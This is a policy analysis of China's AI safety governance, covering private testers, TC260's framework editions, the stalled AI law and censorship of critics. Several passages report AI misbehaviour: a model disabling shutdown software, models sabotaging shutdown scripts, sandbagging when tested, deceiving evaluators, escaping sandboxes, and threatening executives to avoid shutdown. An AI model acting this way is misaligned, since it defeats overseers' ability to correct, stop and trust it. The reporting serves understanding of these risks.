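Concordia AI helped write the Shanghai framework, but the laboratory's staff ran the tests. Concordia calls itself an "independent social enterprise" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), a description that names no funders. Its independence matters beyond its own projects because foreigners rely heavily on its newsletter and reports for information about AI safety in China.

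Concordia AI publishes work that Chinese institutions might dislike, such as its criticism of the disclosures that CAICT collected, but it also needs partners. Five contributors from Concordia AI and three from Zhipu wrote the 2026 framework (Tse and colleagues). Developers are more likely to use a framework that one of them helped to write. The partnership would also make it awkward for Concordia AI to criticise Zhipu for breaking the rules.

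Concordia AI is more cautious when it writes about the government. Its newsletter noted that an official white paper discussed nuclear, biological and cyber issues without mentioning the risks that AI adds to them. It then suggested a harmless explanation, that officials may have wanted to draw attention to China's leading role in a workshop on AI and chemical safety. Concordia AI may have been tactful because it can't risk offending the government, but the explanation may also be correct. Concordia AI noted that other Chinese government bodies had mentioned AI risks in biology and nuclear weapons. On this evidence, the group can point out gaps in official policy, but it is not clear how far it could go in condemning them.

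Another private group, Fangcun AI, ran 34 tests on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026. Its core members come from Tsinghua, and it took no money or special access from DeepSeek. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, in 39% of the tests in which it received a shutdown warning, the model disabled software meant to shut it down. The rate fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use.

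Fangcun suffered no obvious official displeasure for this. The state-run Global Times interviewed its leaders and presented independent testing as an important part of AI safety. In the newspaper's article *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, chief executive Li Xiaojian stressed that his group had not found problems specific to DeepSeek and wanted to highlight challenges common to all large models. Private testers therefore seem free to publish bad results about a leading Chinese developer, at least when they present the results as help for the whole industry.

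### Subjects missing from the tests

Neither state surveillance nor military use by governments is among Shanghai AI Laboratory's seven risk areas, the 13 aspects in Huang and colleagues' study, or the six qualities in the newer MIIT benchmark. The MIIT benchmark includes privacy, but the centre's stated concern is data leaks from models.

An innocent explanation for this omission is that the researchers were measuring what models can do and how they behave, while surveillance depends largely on who uses them. Huang and colleagues also say they chose capability categories that recur in major governance frameworks for frontier AI, so the omission is not peculiar to China.

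But the Shanghai method could have covered surveillance. The laboratory considers who might cause harm, which could include a government. It also tests persuasion and fraud, which are social harms as much as technical ones. A researcher could use much the same method to test how well a model identifies a government's critics from their anonymous posts. The party's limits on public criticism give Chinese researchers an obvious reason to avoid that experiment, but there is no public evidence that anyone told them to avoid it or that they considered it and decided against it.

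The evidence on political speech is stronger, because Chinese testers have said what they count as a risk. When CAICT and Ant Group examined DeepSeek's R1, they found "sensitive categories" in 6% of its reasoning and called this a new type of content security risk. The national chatbot standard also classifies incitement against the socialist system as a risk.

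## The AI Safety Governance Framework and the delayed AI law

The AI Safety Governance Framework is China's fullest official list of AI risks. The standards committee TC260 has published it every September since 2024 under the guidance of the CAC. It covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, none of which are in the chatbot standard. The framework is not legally binding, but a general AI law could turn parts of it into legal duties. The government first put such a law on its agenda in 2023, and China still had none in November 2026.

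### Loss of control in the three editions

The first version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) covered loss of control, warning that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to "seize control from humans". The committee treated this as a distant danger, putting "in the future" in the heading and listing the risk last, among ethical problems such as discrimination and changing attitudes to work and having children.

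The committee also proposed very little to prevent it. A table at the end of the document matches each risk with technical remedies, and the only one for uncontrollable AI is efficient emergency controls for systems in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas. Such controls might help if an AI system in a power station malfunctioned, but they would do nothing about a model that escaped from its developer's laboratory before it was deployed. TC260 had more practical advice on misuse. It told developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of their training data, and to get better at tracing how people use their systems.

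The second edition followed on 15 September 2025 and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. According to Reuters' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), it also described a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in AI's intelligence, after which the AI acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development. The second edition's remedies, which included kill switches, were also more concrete than the first's. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likens the first edition to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual, with more than 30 measures for developing, deploying, running and using AI.

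By the third edition of its framework, released on 14 September 2026, TC260 was describing things that models had already done. The preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI has begun to speed up its own progress through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. The committee calls for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕) over whether this will exceed people's ability to foresee and control it.

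The main text then lists several ways in which a model may depart from what its developer expects. To finish a task, it may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation or get around safeguards. It may also deceive evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions. TC260 gives three examples from industry reports:

- Some models disabled or rewrote a shutdown script so that they could carry on with a task.
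- Some recognised that they were in a test, then performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score.

TC260 names no companies, but the last example resembles the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which Reuters attributes to escaped OpenAI agents. Reuters also reports that in August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the barriers of a test environment at the British AI Security Institute.

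| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 9 September | 15 September | 14 September |
| Where loss of control appears | Last among the ethical risks | In a governing principle | In a principle and among the faults of current models |
| What the drafters feared | Future AI that seeks power | A sudden leap in intelligence, then power-seeking | Self-improving AI, and models that resist shutdown or deceive evaluators |

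The new examples are in the same list as hallucination, an everyday fault of chatbots. This is a big change from 2024, when the framework listed uncontrollable AI after attitudes to having children. Deceptive models are also a problem for China's own approval process, which relies on samples of test questions. A model that recognises a test could give acceptable answers to the testers and different ones to the public. TC260 acknowledges more generally that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less effective.

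TC260 raised the danger of losing control of AI in 2024, before CnAISDA existed and before any company had signed CAICT's pledge. In the third edition, in 2026, the committee added material on self-improvement and deception. Some press accounts get this history wrong. Thorbecke, for example, wrote in December 2026 that the third edition "explicitly adds loss of control risks", which makes China's concern look like a response to the American warnings of 2026.

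### How state aims shape the 2026 text

TC260 opens its principles by saying that China should put equal emphasis on development and safety, treat AI innovation and development as the "first priority" (第一要务), and make preventing risks both the starting point and the goal. These can't all come first, but the party has long used the phrase 第一要务 for development in general, so officials will probably read it as a warning not to slow AI down much for the sake of safety. Under the first principle, regulators should leave room for mistakes in new products and use regulatory sandboxes, trial schemes in which companies can experiment under supervision.

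The 2024 edition also called on readers to "prioritize the innovative development of AI". The language on caution has changed more. In 2024 TC260 wanted timely action against threats to national security, the public interest and people's lawful rights. By 2026 it had added threats to human survival and development, and it wanted research on shared rules for catastrophic risks. These additions suggest that the document is not meant only to help industry. But none of the five principles mentions slowing or pausing development, which Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework recommends for a model in its red zone. TC260 seems to expect that China can manage catastrophic risk while AI keeps advancing.

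TC260 lists foreign export controls among the risks to computing facilities, alongside flawed chips and insecure software. It accuses "individual countries" of using technology monopolies and export controls to block the global AI supply chain, and warns that this could cut off supplies of chips, software, tools and services. The United States is the obvious target, although TC260 doesn't name it.

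A shortage of chips mainly makes it harder for China to develop AI. It does not make a model deceive its evaluators or help someone build a weapon, although suddenly losing access to a foreign AI service could endanger people, for instance in a hospital that depends on it. The entry makes sense only if *anquan* here includes the economic security of the state.

TC260 doesn't object to export controls in principle. In the 2024 edition, it already listed foreign restrictions as a risk, but it also told developers who supply models abroad to comply with export control requirements. Its remedies for the supply chain included jointly developing AI chips and software and diversifying suppliers, which is as much industrial policy as safety policy. Classifying foreign restrictions as a safety risk may also help China diplomatically, because officials can present the lifting of American controls as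 a contribution to AI safety.

In the framework, TC260 writes that the developer of a closed model designs the safeguards alone, that its rules are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit, and that users cannot adjust them. This criticism suits Chinese companies, which have built their reputation abroad on open models. The most prominent closed models are American, and China's state security minister had named two of them as a danger to Chinese infrastructure the day before the framework came out.

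In the same entry, the committee also warns that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. Both criticisms are fair. According to Reuters, Hugging Face used Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 to investigate the July intrusion because more tightly restricted American models were less helpful. An attacker would have the same freedom to use GLM-5.2.

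The complaint that users cannot adjust a closed model is a strange safety argument, since people remove an open model's safeguards by adjusting it. It is easier to understand as an objection to depending on foreign companies' rules. The difficulty of auditing closed models is a more serious problem. Chinese regulators could partly solve it at home by requiring Alibaba, which keeps its most powerful model closed, to admit outside auditors.

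Smaller changes also reflect state aims. In 2024 TC260 supported an international AI institution within the United Nations. The 2026 principle on cooperation names WAICO, which China had launched two months earlier, as an authoritative and open platform.

The concern about loss of control can still be sincere. Thorbecke points out that the party is obsessed with control and has little reason to let autonomous machines operate unchecked if they could threaten its power. On this reading, the state's interests strengthen the case for guarding against rogue AI, though they also broaden "safety" to include chips and market share.

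### Guidance without legal force

No edition of the framework is binding. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a television interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the third edition was "not mandatory" but served as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. The official announcement of the second edition called it a technical document of the standards committee. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) attributed the second edition to "the Chinese government", which makes it sound more like law than it is.

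Companies still have reason to read the framework. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the CAC's data and technology centre among the drafters of the third edition, along with research institutes and companies. Geopolitechs argues that the CAC became more cautious about issuing binding rules after 2023 and has used the annual framework to keep its influence. TC260 has also turned guidance into a standard before, with its method for testing chatbots.

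But regulators may not act on TC260's recommendations. In 2024 the committee proposed that China register AI systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", as well as those in certain industries. These systems would have needed safeguards at every stage from design to maintenance. The capability threshold would have applied whether or not the public could use a system. TC260 didn't say where the threshold should be, and no regulator is known to have set one in the following two years.

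The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model and reduce the risks. The amount of computation is a crude measure of danger, but it lets a company work out in advance whether the rule applies.

### The national AI law

The State Council publishes a legislative plan each year with two lists of bills. The first list contains bills that ministries intend to submit to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most Chinese laws. The second contains bills that they are only preparing to submit. The AI law was never on the first list from 2023 to 2025.

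The AI law entered the State Council's legislative plan in June 2023. Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) linked this to the rapid development of ChatGPT and similar technology. The plan's annex, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), shows that this was a modest commitment. Its first list had 17 bills, and the AI law was on a second list of more than 30, between a broadcasting law and a law on pharmacists. The 2024 plan also put it on the second list.

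In May 2025 the State Council dropped the AI law from its annual legislative plan. *《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2025) lists 16 bills to submit and 25 in preparation, none of them on AI. The official summary, Xinhua's *China's State Council outlines legislative priorities for 2025* (2025), highlighted bills on development planning and finance. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) understates the change in saying that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder".

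The State Council's annex gives no reason for the omission. The omission shows that the bill was no longer scheduled, but not that officials had abandoned the idea. Several deputies to the National People's Congress had proposed a comprehensive AI law at that year's session. Geopolitechs (2025) reports that Legal Daily put their proposals on its front page in June, a month after the plan came out, and that the Congress's website republished the article.

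Officials gradually returned to the AI law in 2026. In March, the head of the Standing Committee, Zhao Leji, promised only to strengthen research on AI legislation (聯合新聞網's *人大：加強 AI 領域立法*). Three days later, the justice minister, He Rong, said the government would accelerate that research (Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy*, 2026).

The wording became firmer on 11 May, when the State Council and the Standing Committee published their plans for the year, which are quoted in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). The State Council wanted to speed up "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI" (人工智能健康发展综合性立法). The Standing Committee asked the bodies concerned to research and draft bills on the subject, which it would review "as circumstances permit" (视情安排审议). That phrase does not commit the legislature to act before the end of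 the year.

On 31 July NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi promised to speed up the AI law and said he wanted AI, like a fine horse, to run both fast and steadily (TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*, 2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) gives no date for a draft and notes that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

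Thorbecke described Wang's announcement as a plan for "legislation covering the full life cycle of AI". In Caixin's account, however, Wang used the phrase "full life cycle" (全生命周期) for safety standards and ethical norms, and mentioned these alongside laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. The difference matters because many Chinese standards are voluntary. A law covering the full life cycle could regulate a model during training, or one that a company uses only in-house, but Wang's reported remarks don't commit the government to such a law.

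Cities and provinces have meanwhile begun to write their own AI rules. 瞭望's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) describes them as exploratory steps toward later, more forward-looking safety regulation. Local experiments often precede national laws in China, so these rules are some evidence that the central government is preparing seriously, though they also give officials another reason to wait.

### AI Plus and the rules for agents

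The government has been far more specific about how widely it wants people to use AI. The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 (*关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见*) set a target of more than 70% use of new smart devices, agents and similar products by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The plan also calls for China to enter a new stage as an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. Because the usage target combines devices with agents, a phone with a built-in AI assistant might well count towards it.

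CSET's translators note that the policy also emphasises the value of open-source AI. The State Council mentions that AI should be secure and controllable. But officials who want to please Beijing can report the share of people using AI each year, and they have no comparable figure for safety.

The NDRC promotes the AI Plus plan and speaks publicly for the future law. At the November briefing where Wang discussed legislation, he also announced plans to deepen AI Plus, starting with dangerous or tedious work such as mining and emergency rescue. According to IT之家's *国家发改委：强化对 AI 就业替代风险监测预警，做好兜底性、普惠性社会保障*, he promised to monitor job losses, trace deepfakes and leaks of private data, and protect people from emotional dependence on AI. Wang's department therefore has a strong interest in making AI acceptable to the public, though perhaps less interest in a rule that would delay a product. Because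 a serious accident would also set back adoption, promoting AI and regulating its safety do not always conflict.

The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued their policy on agents in May 2026, nine months into this campaign. According to Reuters, it lists data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities as risks, along with "operational loss of control". The agencies sensibly ask developers to get better at stopping agents, but they set no minimum. The rule that users should keep the final decision will become harder to follow as agents take on longer tasks, because people who use agents to save time will not want to approve every step.

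The mandatory national standard on agent safety, which is still being drafted, could be much more demanding. Under China's Standardisation Law, companies may not sell products or provide services that fail a mandatory standard. The drafters could therefore make the ability to stop an agent a legal requirement before the legislature passes a general AI law. They could also draw on the 2026 framework, in which TC260 included a separate appendix on managing the risks of agents.

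Even a strict agent standard might leave gaps. It would apply to products because they are agents, regardless of how capable the underlying model is, so it could miss a model that can explain how to make a pathogen but does not act on its own. Unless the drafters say otherwise, it may also not cover agents that a developer runs only inside its own laboratory, perhaps to help train the next model. The self-improvement described in the 2026 framework would probably begin there.

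### Whether a laboratory can skip dangerous-capability tests

SemiAnalysis claimed in October 2026 that a Chinese laboratory can obey every current rule without evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities. The table compares the main national documents.

| Document | Legal force | What it applies to | Dangerous-capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding | Services for the public | Not required |
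| Revised Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Binding | Network security in general | Not required |
| Agent policy (May 2026) | Guidelines | Agents | Not required |
| Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | None | AI in general | Not required |
| Agent safety standard (in drafting) | Binding once in force | Agents | Not yet known |

The claim seems correct for these rules. If a company's new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the 2023 measures would not cover it as long as the company used it only in-house, and the tests for a public chatbot leave out weapons. Because the measures regulate services, they may also not apply if the company only publishes the model's weights and runs no service in China.

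The revised Cybersecurity Law looks like the best candidate for an exception. It took effect on 1 January 2026 with new provisions on AI (Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*, 2026). Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily that they provided a solid legal basis for reliable and controllable AI. But the provisions mainly set tasks for the state, such as supporting research and strengthening risk monitoring. They do not create a testing requirement for developers, though a regulator could use them to justify one.

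Zhi also mentioned China's Civil Code and Criminal Law, general laws that apply to AI too. A developer that helped someone build a weapon could face prosecution. This gives companies a reason to be careful, but the courts would usually become involved only after the harm, while a duty to test would apply earlier.

SemiAnalysis's claim is about what the law requires, not what companies do or what officials may demand in private. Tencent reported on Hy4's biological and cyber risks without any known legal duty to do so, and DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment. When the CAC reviews a public chatbot, it could ask for a test that appears in no standard, but there is no public evidence that it has asked a company to test for weapons or loss-of-control risks.

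### The case for targeted rules

Zhi thinks China has been right not to rush a general AI law. He argues that AI has so many uses that rules for particular fields can be more precise, while a law that tries to cover everything may end up as empty principles. China already has experience with what officials call "small, fast and agile" (小快灵) lawmaking, and court cases and local rules will provide material for a later law. He would wait until lawmakers better understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how the existing rules work.

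Much in China's record supports this argument. The CAC's generative AI measures went from draft to binding rules in about four months, while the AI law still had not passed more than three years after it first appeared in a legislative plan. Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, adds that regulators could reuse methods developed for social media, online games and e-commerce. Older rules could also be enough, as they were when an app store removed ChatGPT apps in July 2023.

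The state can also influence developers because it approves services, funds laboratories and owns some of the companies. A developer would find it hard to refuse a request from the CAC or MIIT for a particular safety test, even if the request had no legal basis. If a model turned out to be dangerous, officials could probably restrict it sooner than a legislature could pass a bill. Western governments might find the same intervention harder to justify in court.

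But regulators have had these powers for years and have mostly used them on content. The CAC issued binding rules on chatbots within months of ChatGPT's release. TC260 named biological weapons and uncontrollable AI as risks in September 2024, but two years later China still had no binding test for either. Regulators could have written a narrow rule on dangerous capabilities at any time without a general law, but they chose to deal with other subjects first.

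Informal pressure also has drawbacks. Companies cannot prepare for unpublished demands, and outsiders cannot check whether officials made them. The pressure may disappear when economic growth becomes more urgent, or fall only on the large companies that regulators know well.

A general AI law wouldn't necessarily address dangerous capabilities. Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years are the supply of data and computing power, stronger legal backing for algorithm filing and safety assessments, clearer liability, and China's role in global governance. He also wants lawmakers to emphasize encouraging innovation. Dangerous capabilities are not among his priorities, although stronger safety assessments could one day include them.

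Dai's proposal leaves more room for such tests. He wants the law to focus on a basic framework for which body decides what, and by which procedure, while giving companies some freedom to experiment. Such a law could let one agency require a dangerous-capability evaluation. The agency could then specify the test in a technical standard and update it as models improve.

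## Criticism of AI that Chinese authorities have suppressed

Chinese legal scholars can argue openly about when the country should pass an AI law, but they have much less freedom to object to the state's use of AI for surveillance. Censors have repeatedly deleted such objections and have also removed articles about access to foreign AI tools and AI in creative work. Newspapers and party journals still print a good deal of criticism on other subjects, including warnings that AI could escape human control.

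### Lao Dongyan

Lao Dongyan, a professor of criminal law at Tsinghua University, is the best-known Chinese critic of facial recognition. In October 2019 she read that the Beijing subway planned to use it to screen passengers, supposedly to get them through security faster. In *The hidden worries of facial recognition technology*, an essay on her public WeChat account, Lao (2019) objected that nobody had asked passengers for their consent. The subway had held a hearing before changing its fares, but had not held one on facial recognition. It had not explained how it would sort people into groups, so a passenger put in the wrong group would have no clear way to appeal. Lao also doubted that the system would save time, and thought that saving time would not justify it.

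Lao's main fear was the government. A woman who worked in the media had told Lao that she worried about companies misusing her data, but not about the police. Lao disagreed, because a company could at most cost her some money, while an official could take her job, her freedom or her life. She ended by asking the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress to review whether the plan was legitimate.

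The essay was a direct attack on state surveillance, but there is no report that censors removed it. Many people shared it, according to *Lao Dongyan*, a profile by China Digital Times, a nonprofit that archives censored Chinese texts. In 2020 Lao led homeowners who opposed compulsory facial recognition at the entrance to their gated community.

Censors were less tolerant during the pandemic. On 29 January 2022 Lao wrote on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, that the authorities were using Covid as a pretext for controlling people by methods including facial recognition. The post disappeared within 20 minutes, according to CCAS, an Indian research group. In May censors deleted another post, in which she called for legislation on the data officials were collecting to control the virus and wrote: "I'm human, not a zoo animal." Radio Free Asia's *Chinese censors delete post hitting out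 at mass, high-tech pandemic surveillance* (2022) reports that she returned to the subject two days later and tagged the Supreme People's Court.

In September 2022, a month before a party congress, Lao's followers found her Weibo account empty. Chen could not establish how or why this happened (*Another China policy critic vanishes from social media ahead of party congress*). Lao declined to comment, and she may have emptied the account herself.

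The clearest sanction against her came in 2024, after the Ministry of Public Security and the CAC published a draft plan for a national internet ID on 26 July. People would prove their identity through a government system instead of giving their details to each company. Officials described the ID as voluntary and good for privacy. To join the pilot scheme, users had to submit national identity documents and have their faces scanned.

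Lao wrote on Weibo on 30 July that the real intention of the proposed digital ID was to tighten control over what individuals say online, according to Bloomberg's *China's Proposed Digital ID System Stokes Fears of Overreach* (2024). She compared the ID with pandemic health apps and warned that going online could become a privilege that requires permission. The post soon disappeared. Biometric Update's *China censors online criticism of digital ID plan*, citing the South China Morning Post, adds that her account, which had 800,000 followers, was muted for 90 days.

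Posts about the plan by two other professors, Huang Yusheng of Tsinghua and Shen Kui of Peking University, were also removed. USALI's *This Week in Asian Law* (2024) reports that Huang's Weibo account was permanently banned, a harsher penalty than Lao's. ARTICLE 19's *China's Draft Internet ID Measure Analysis* (2025) mentions a philosophy professor, apparently Huang, who permanently lost his account over a critical essay.

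Several news organisations quoted the deleted posts or found copies, so there is little doubt that these deletions happened. The American government broadcaster VOA found that many deleted comments survived only on foreign sites such as X and Free Weibo, which saves posts that Weibo or its users remove. It is less clear who ordered the deletions.

Yaqiu Wang's *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) says that state media attacked Lao too, but Biometric Update mentions only attacks by social media communities aligned with the government. The difference matters because an article in a state newspaper reflects an official decision, while nationalist users may act without instructions.

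The authorities may have had reasons other than Lao's criticism of AI for their treatment of her. She had criticised Covid restrictions for two years, and CCAS notes that she also signed a letter supporting Xu Zhangrun, a Tsinghua colleague suspended for criticising the party. The internet ID is also not mainly an AI system, although its pilot used facial recognition. Lao's case is therefore good evidence of how the authorities treat an independent critic of surveillance, but much weaker evidence of how they would treat an engineer worried about a dangerous model.

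### Articles about foreign tools and creative work

Wang also reports that the state has censored articles with no obvious connection to surveillance. Some urged the government to allow foreign AI tools. Others asked whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from the rest of the world, or warned that widespread use of AI in creative industries would lower the quality of the work.

She describes these articles in a single sentence and does not say who wrote them, when they appeared or what else they contained. They are weaker evidence than Lao's posts, whose wording survives, because the censors might have objected to a remark about something other than AI tools.

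The first two subjects would understandably be sensitive. China has long blocked ChatGPT, and for a while Chinese developers got around this by connecting their own software directly to OpenAI's models. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* reports that OpenAI closed that route in 2024. Both Beijing and OpenAI therefore block access, but a Chinese writer who asks Beijing to restore it is criticising the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites.

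The government is still strengthening that system. Leaked documents described by the rights group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) indicate that the system has become much better at recognising the VPN software people use to get past it. Foreign chatbots would also bypass the CAC's approval process and could answer questions about Tiananmen that Chinese models must avoid.

The suppression of the article about creative work is harder to explain. A complaint about poor results might look like criticism of the AI Plus policy. But the article may also have blamed a particular official or company, or a cautious moderator may have gone too far.

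### How critics lose their audience

Chinese platforms do much of the censoring themselves. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, by the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law (2026), describes how software scans posts and blocks or flags them, and human reviewers then decide the ambiguous cases. Law gives an example from September 2025, when microphones at a military parade caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and very long lives. A WeChat user joked about this in a private message to a colleague, who never received it.

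Censorship software still has trouble with new puns and coded language. People who expect censorship write less openly, which leaves fewer examples of dissent to train it on. Platforms therefore still need human reviewers, who have to guess what officials want. Some deletions probably reflect a reviewer's caution more than a decision in Beijing.

Suspending an account harms a critic more than deleting a post because the critic also loses an audience that took years to build. The authorities occasionally announce suspensions. Fortune (2016) reported that the CAC publicly confirmed that it had banned the accounts of Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon with millions of followers. The CAC did not say which of his comments had led to the ban, so other users had to infer the rule.

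Users can also be punished for drawing attention to censorship. In August 2024 Weibo suspended more than ten accounts for "hyping the censorship of other accounts", according to HRIC. The record of censorship therefore depends heavily on archives outside China. The Star's *As China's Internet disappears, 'we lose parts of our collective memory'* (2024) mentions China Digital Times, Greatfire.org and the China Unofficial Archives. Archivists and foreign reporters are more likely to notice a professor with 800,000 followers than an unknown user, so the known cases are probably not typical.

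The authorities can limit the reach of professional journalism without deleting it. The CAC keeps a list of news sources that other websites may repost. Lingua Sinica, a newsletter from the China Media Project, reports that the CAC removed the business publisher Caixin from the list in 2021 and the magazine Sanlian Life Weekly in 2025. The latest update expanded the list from 1,358 sources to 1,459, mostly by adding local government platforms.

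Index on Censorship's *China is punishing online influencers for spreading doom and gloom* (2025) describes a CAC campaign against pessimism, during which the authorities temporarily removed Zhang Xuefeng, an education influencer, from social media. There is no sign that AI was the reason, but such a campaign makes it riskier to tell young people that AI will leave them without careers.

Chinese censors delete individuals' criticism, and the country also lacks independent organisations that could continue it. Wang writes that since Xi came to power in 2012, the government has crushed independent advocacy groups, imprisoned human rights lawyers, and silenced labour and free-speech activists. In the United States, similar groups warn about AI surveillance and press employers over job losses, and parents have sued chatbot companies over their children's suicides. Chinese users can complain about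 a bad product, but they have no independent union or digital rights group to take up their complaints.

Even small outlets for labour issues have closed. Lingua Sinica gives the example of Jingshi Scholars, a university-based account that covered labour rights and the lives of migrant workers in Beijing. The university took over editorial control in 2017 after a sensitive article. The account stopped publishing and eventually disappeared.

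Public mockery is also risky. Witnesses at Halloween celebrations in Shanghai in 2023 saw police questioning a man dressed as a surveillance camera. The public never learned what happened to him. The next year, the city confined the festivities to designated venues and warned participants in advance.

The loss of independent groups probably matters more than the deletions, because Lao could replace a deleted post within two days, but an organisation takes years to build. The government was dismantling these groups long before ChatGPT, so it did not do so to protect the AI industry. The industry still benefits, and the lack of organised opposition is a reason to be cautious about surveys that find the Chinese public enthusiastic about AI.

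### Pressure on company leaders

Chinese technology executives have other reasons to be careful. When Meta tried to buy Manus, a Chinese AI company, the government investigated, barred Manus executives from leaving the country, and eventually blocked the sale on national security grounds. Wang also cites Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, who criticised China's financial regulators and then largely withdrew from public view for about five years.

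Wang thinks experiences like these have taught founders to know their place. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, rarely gives interviews. When asked why he builds humanoid robots, the head of the robot maker Unitree always says that they make money. American executives such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk, by contrast, make sweeping predictions about how AI will change civilisation.

The travel ban, the blocked sale and Ma's withdrawal are documented, but their effect on what AI founders say is an inference. Ma's case supports that inference better than the Manus dispute does, because his trouble followed a public criticism, though one about finance. The Manus dispute concerned the sale of a company to foreigners, so its obvious lesson for founders is to get permission before selling.

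Founders might also keep quiet to protect commercial secrets or because they dislike publicity, and Unitree's answer may be true. Some Chinese executives do criticise their own industry. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, said in 2023 that building one foundation model after another was a tremendous waste of social resources. Tencent's chief AI scientist warned in November 2026 that open models could soon cause real harm. Neither questioned the state's right to decide what AI is for, which is probably the subject where fear has the most influence.

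### What the press prints

Daniel Fu's *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (2025) collects dozens of critical remarks, mostly published in Chinese newspapers, journals and news sites. Many concern wasteful spending by local governments. Pan Helin, an economist on an MIIT expert committee, warned that blind support for new industries could create far too much capacity. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences feared "a tangle of bad debts" if every province and city built the same things. In July 2025, Xi asked officials whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and the People's Daily printed the question.

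Other critics think the technology is overrated. Sun Weimin, the chief engineer of the CAC, said that large models were still some way from being real tools of production. The Tencent Research Institute argued that much of the economic growth linked to AI had come from investment rather than higher productivity. Song-Chun Zhu, who runs a state-backed programme to build human-level AI, called the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance".

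Economists also write about job losses. Nie Huihua of Renmin University said that AI benefits business owners, not workers. In Qiushi, the party's main theoretical journal, Li Tao of Beijing Normal University called for an "employment-first" strategy, which could include better unemployment insurance and pensions. Wang mentions a Chinese court that ruled it illegal for a company to dismiss an employee because AI had taken over his job. The case led to wide public discussion, mostly about how to balance innovation with protecting workers.

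The authorities also allow discussion of AI-related fraud and exploitation. Qi Xiangdong, the chairman of a cybersecurity firm with government contracts, warned in the newspaper of China's main political advisory body about deepfake scams. Sixth Tone, a state-backed English-language website, has reported on sites that sell lessons in making AI pornography and on the rural workers behind the AI boom.

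Experts can also say that AI may become uncontrollable. Fu quotes Andrew Yao, who spoke of "existential risks" and described a model that sent threatening emails to company executives to avoid being shut down. A Chinese science news site published his remarks in June 2025.

### Where the line seems to be

The table sets the known deletions beside published criticism on the same subjects.

| Subject | Deleted | Published |
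|---|---|---|
| State surveillance | Lao's posts of 2022 and 2024; Huang's and Shen's criticism of the internet ID | Lao's essay of 2019; a Caixin report on the internet ID |
| Isolation from foreign AI | Articles on foreign tools and the "AI island" | A scientist's remark on the shortage of Chinese training data |
| Creative work | An article or articles on falling quality | A Sixth Tone report on AI actors |
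| Local investment and hype | None known | Many articles, and Xi's own question |
| Job losses and scams | None known | Many articles |
| Loss of control | None known | Warnings by Yao and others |

Most of the permitted critics want the state to manage AI better by coordinating the provinces, helping unemployed workers, catching fraudsters or keeping machines under human control. Lao and the writers who wanted foreign tools were asking the state to give up some control over what it knows about people or what they can use. The censors seem to object much more to requests that the state give up control than to criticism of AI itself.

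This explains a good deal, but there are several exceptions. In a 2019 essay, Lao asked the state to give up a form of surveillance, and the essay apparently stayed online. Public debate was freer then. A commentary on the website of Guangming Daily, a party newspaper, had just compared facial recognition to the ancient punishment of tattooing criminals.

*Will Certification Be Required to Access the Internet* (2024), from the business publisher Caixin Global, is a better counterexample because it appeared on 31 July 2024, a day after Lao's Weibo post, and printed the substance of what Weibo removed. It reports Lao's argument that the government had no legal basis for extending a tool of criminal investigation to the whole population. It also reports Shen's objection that the ID would combine people's scattered online activity into a single profile and make them censor themselves.

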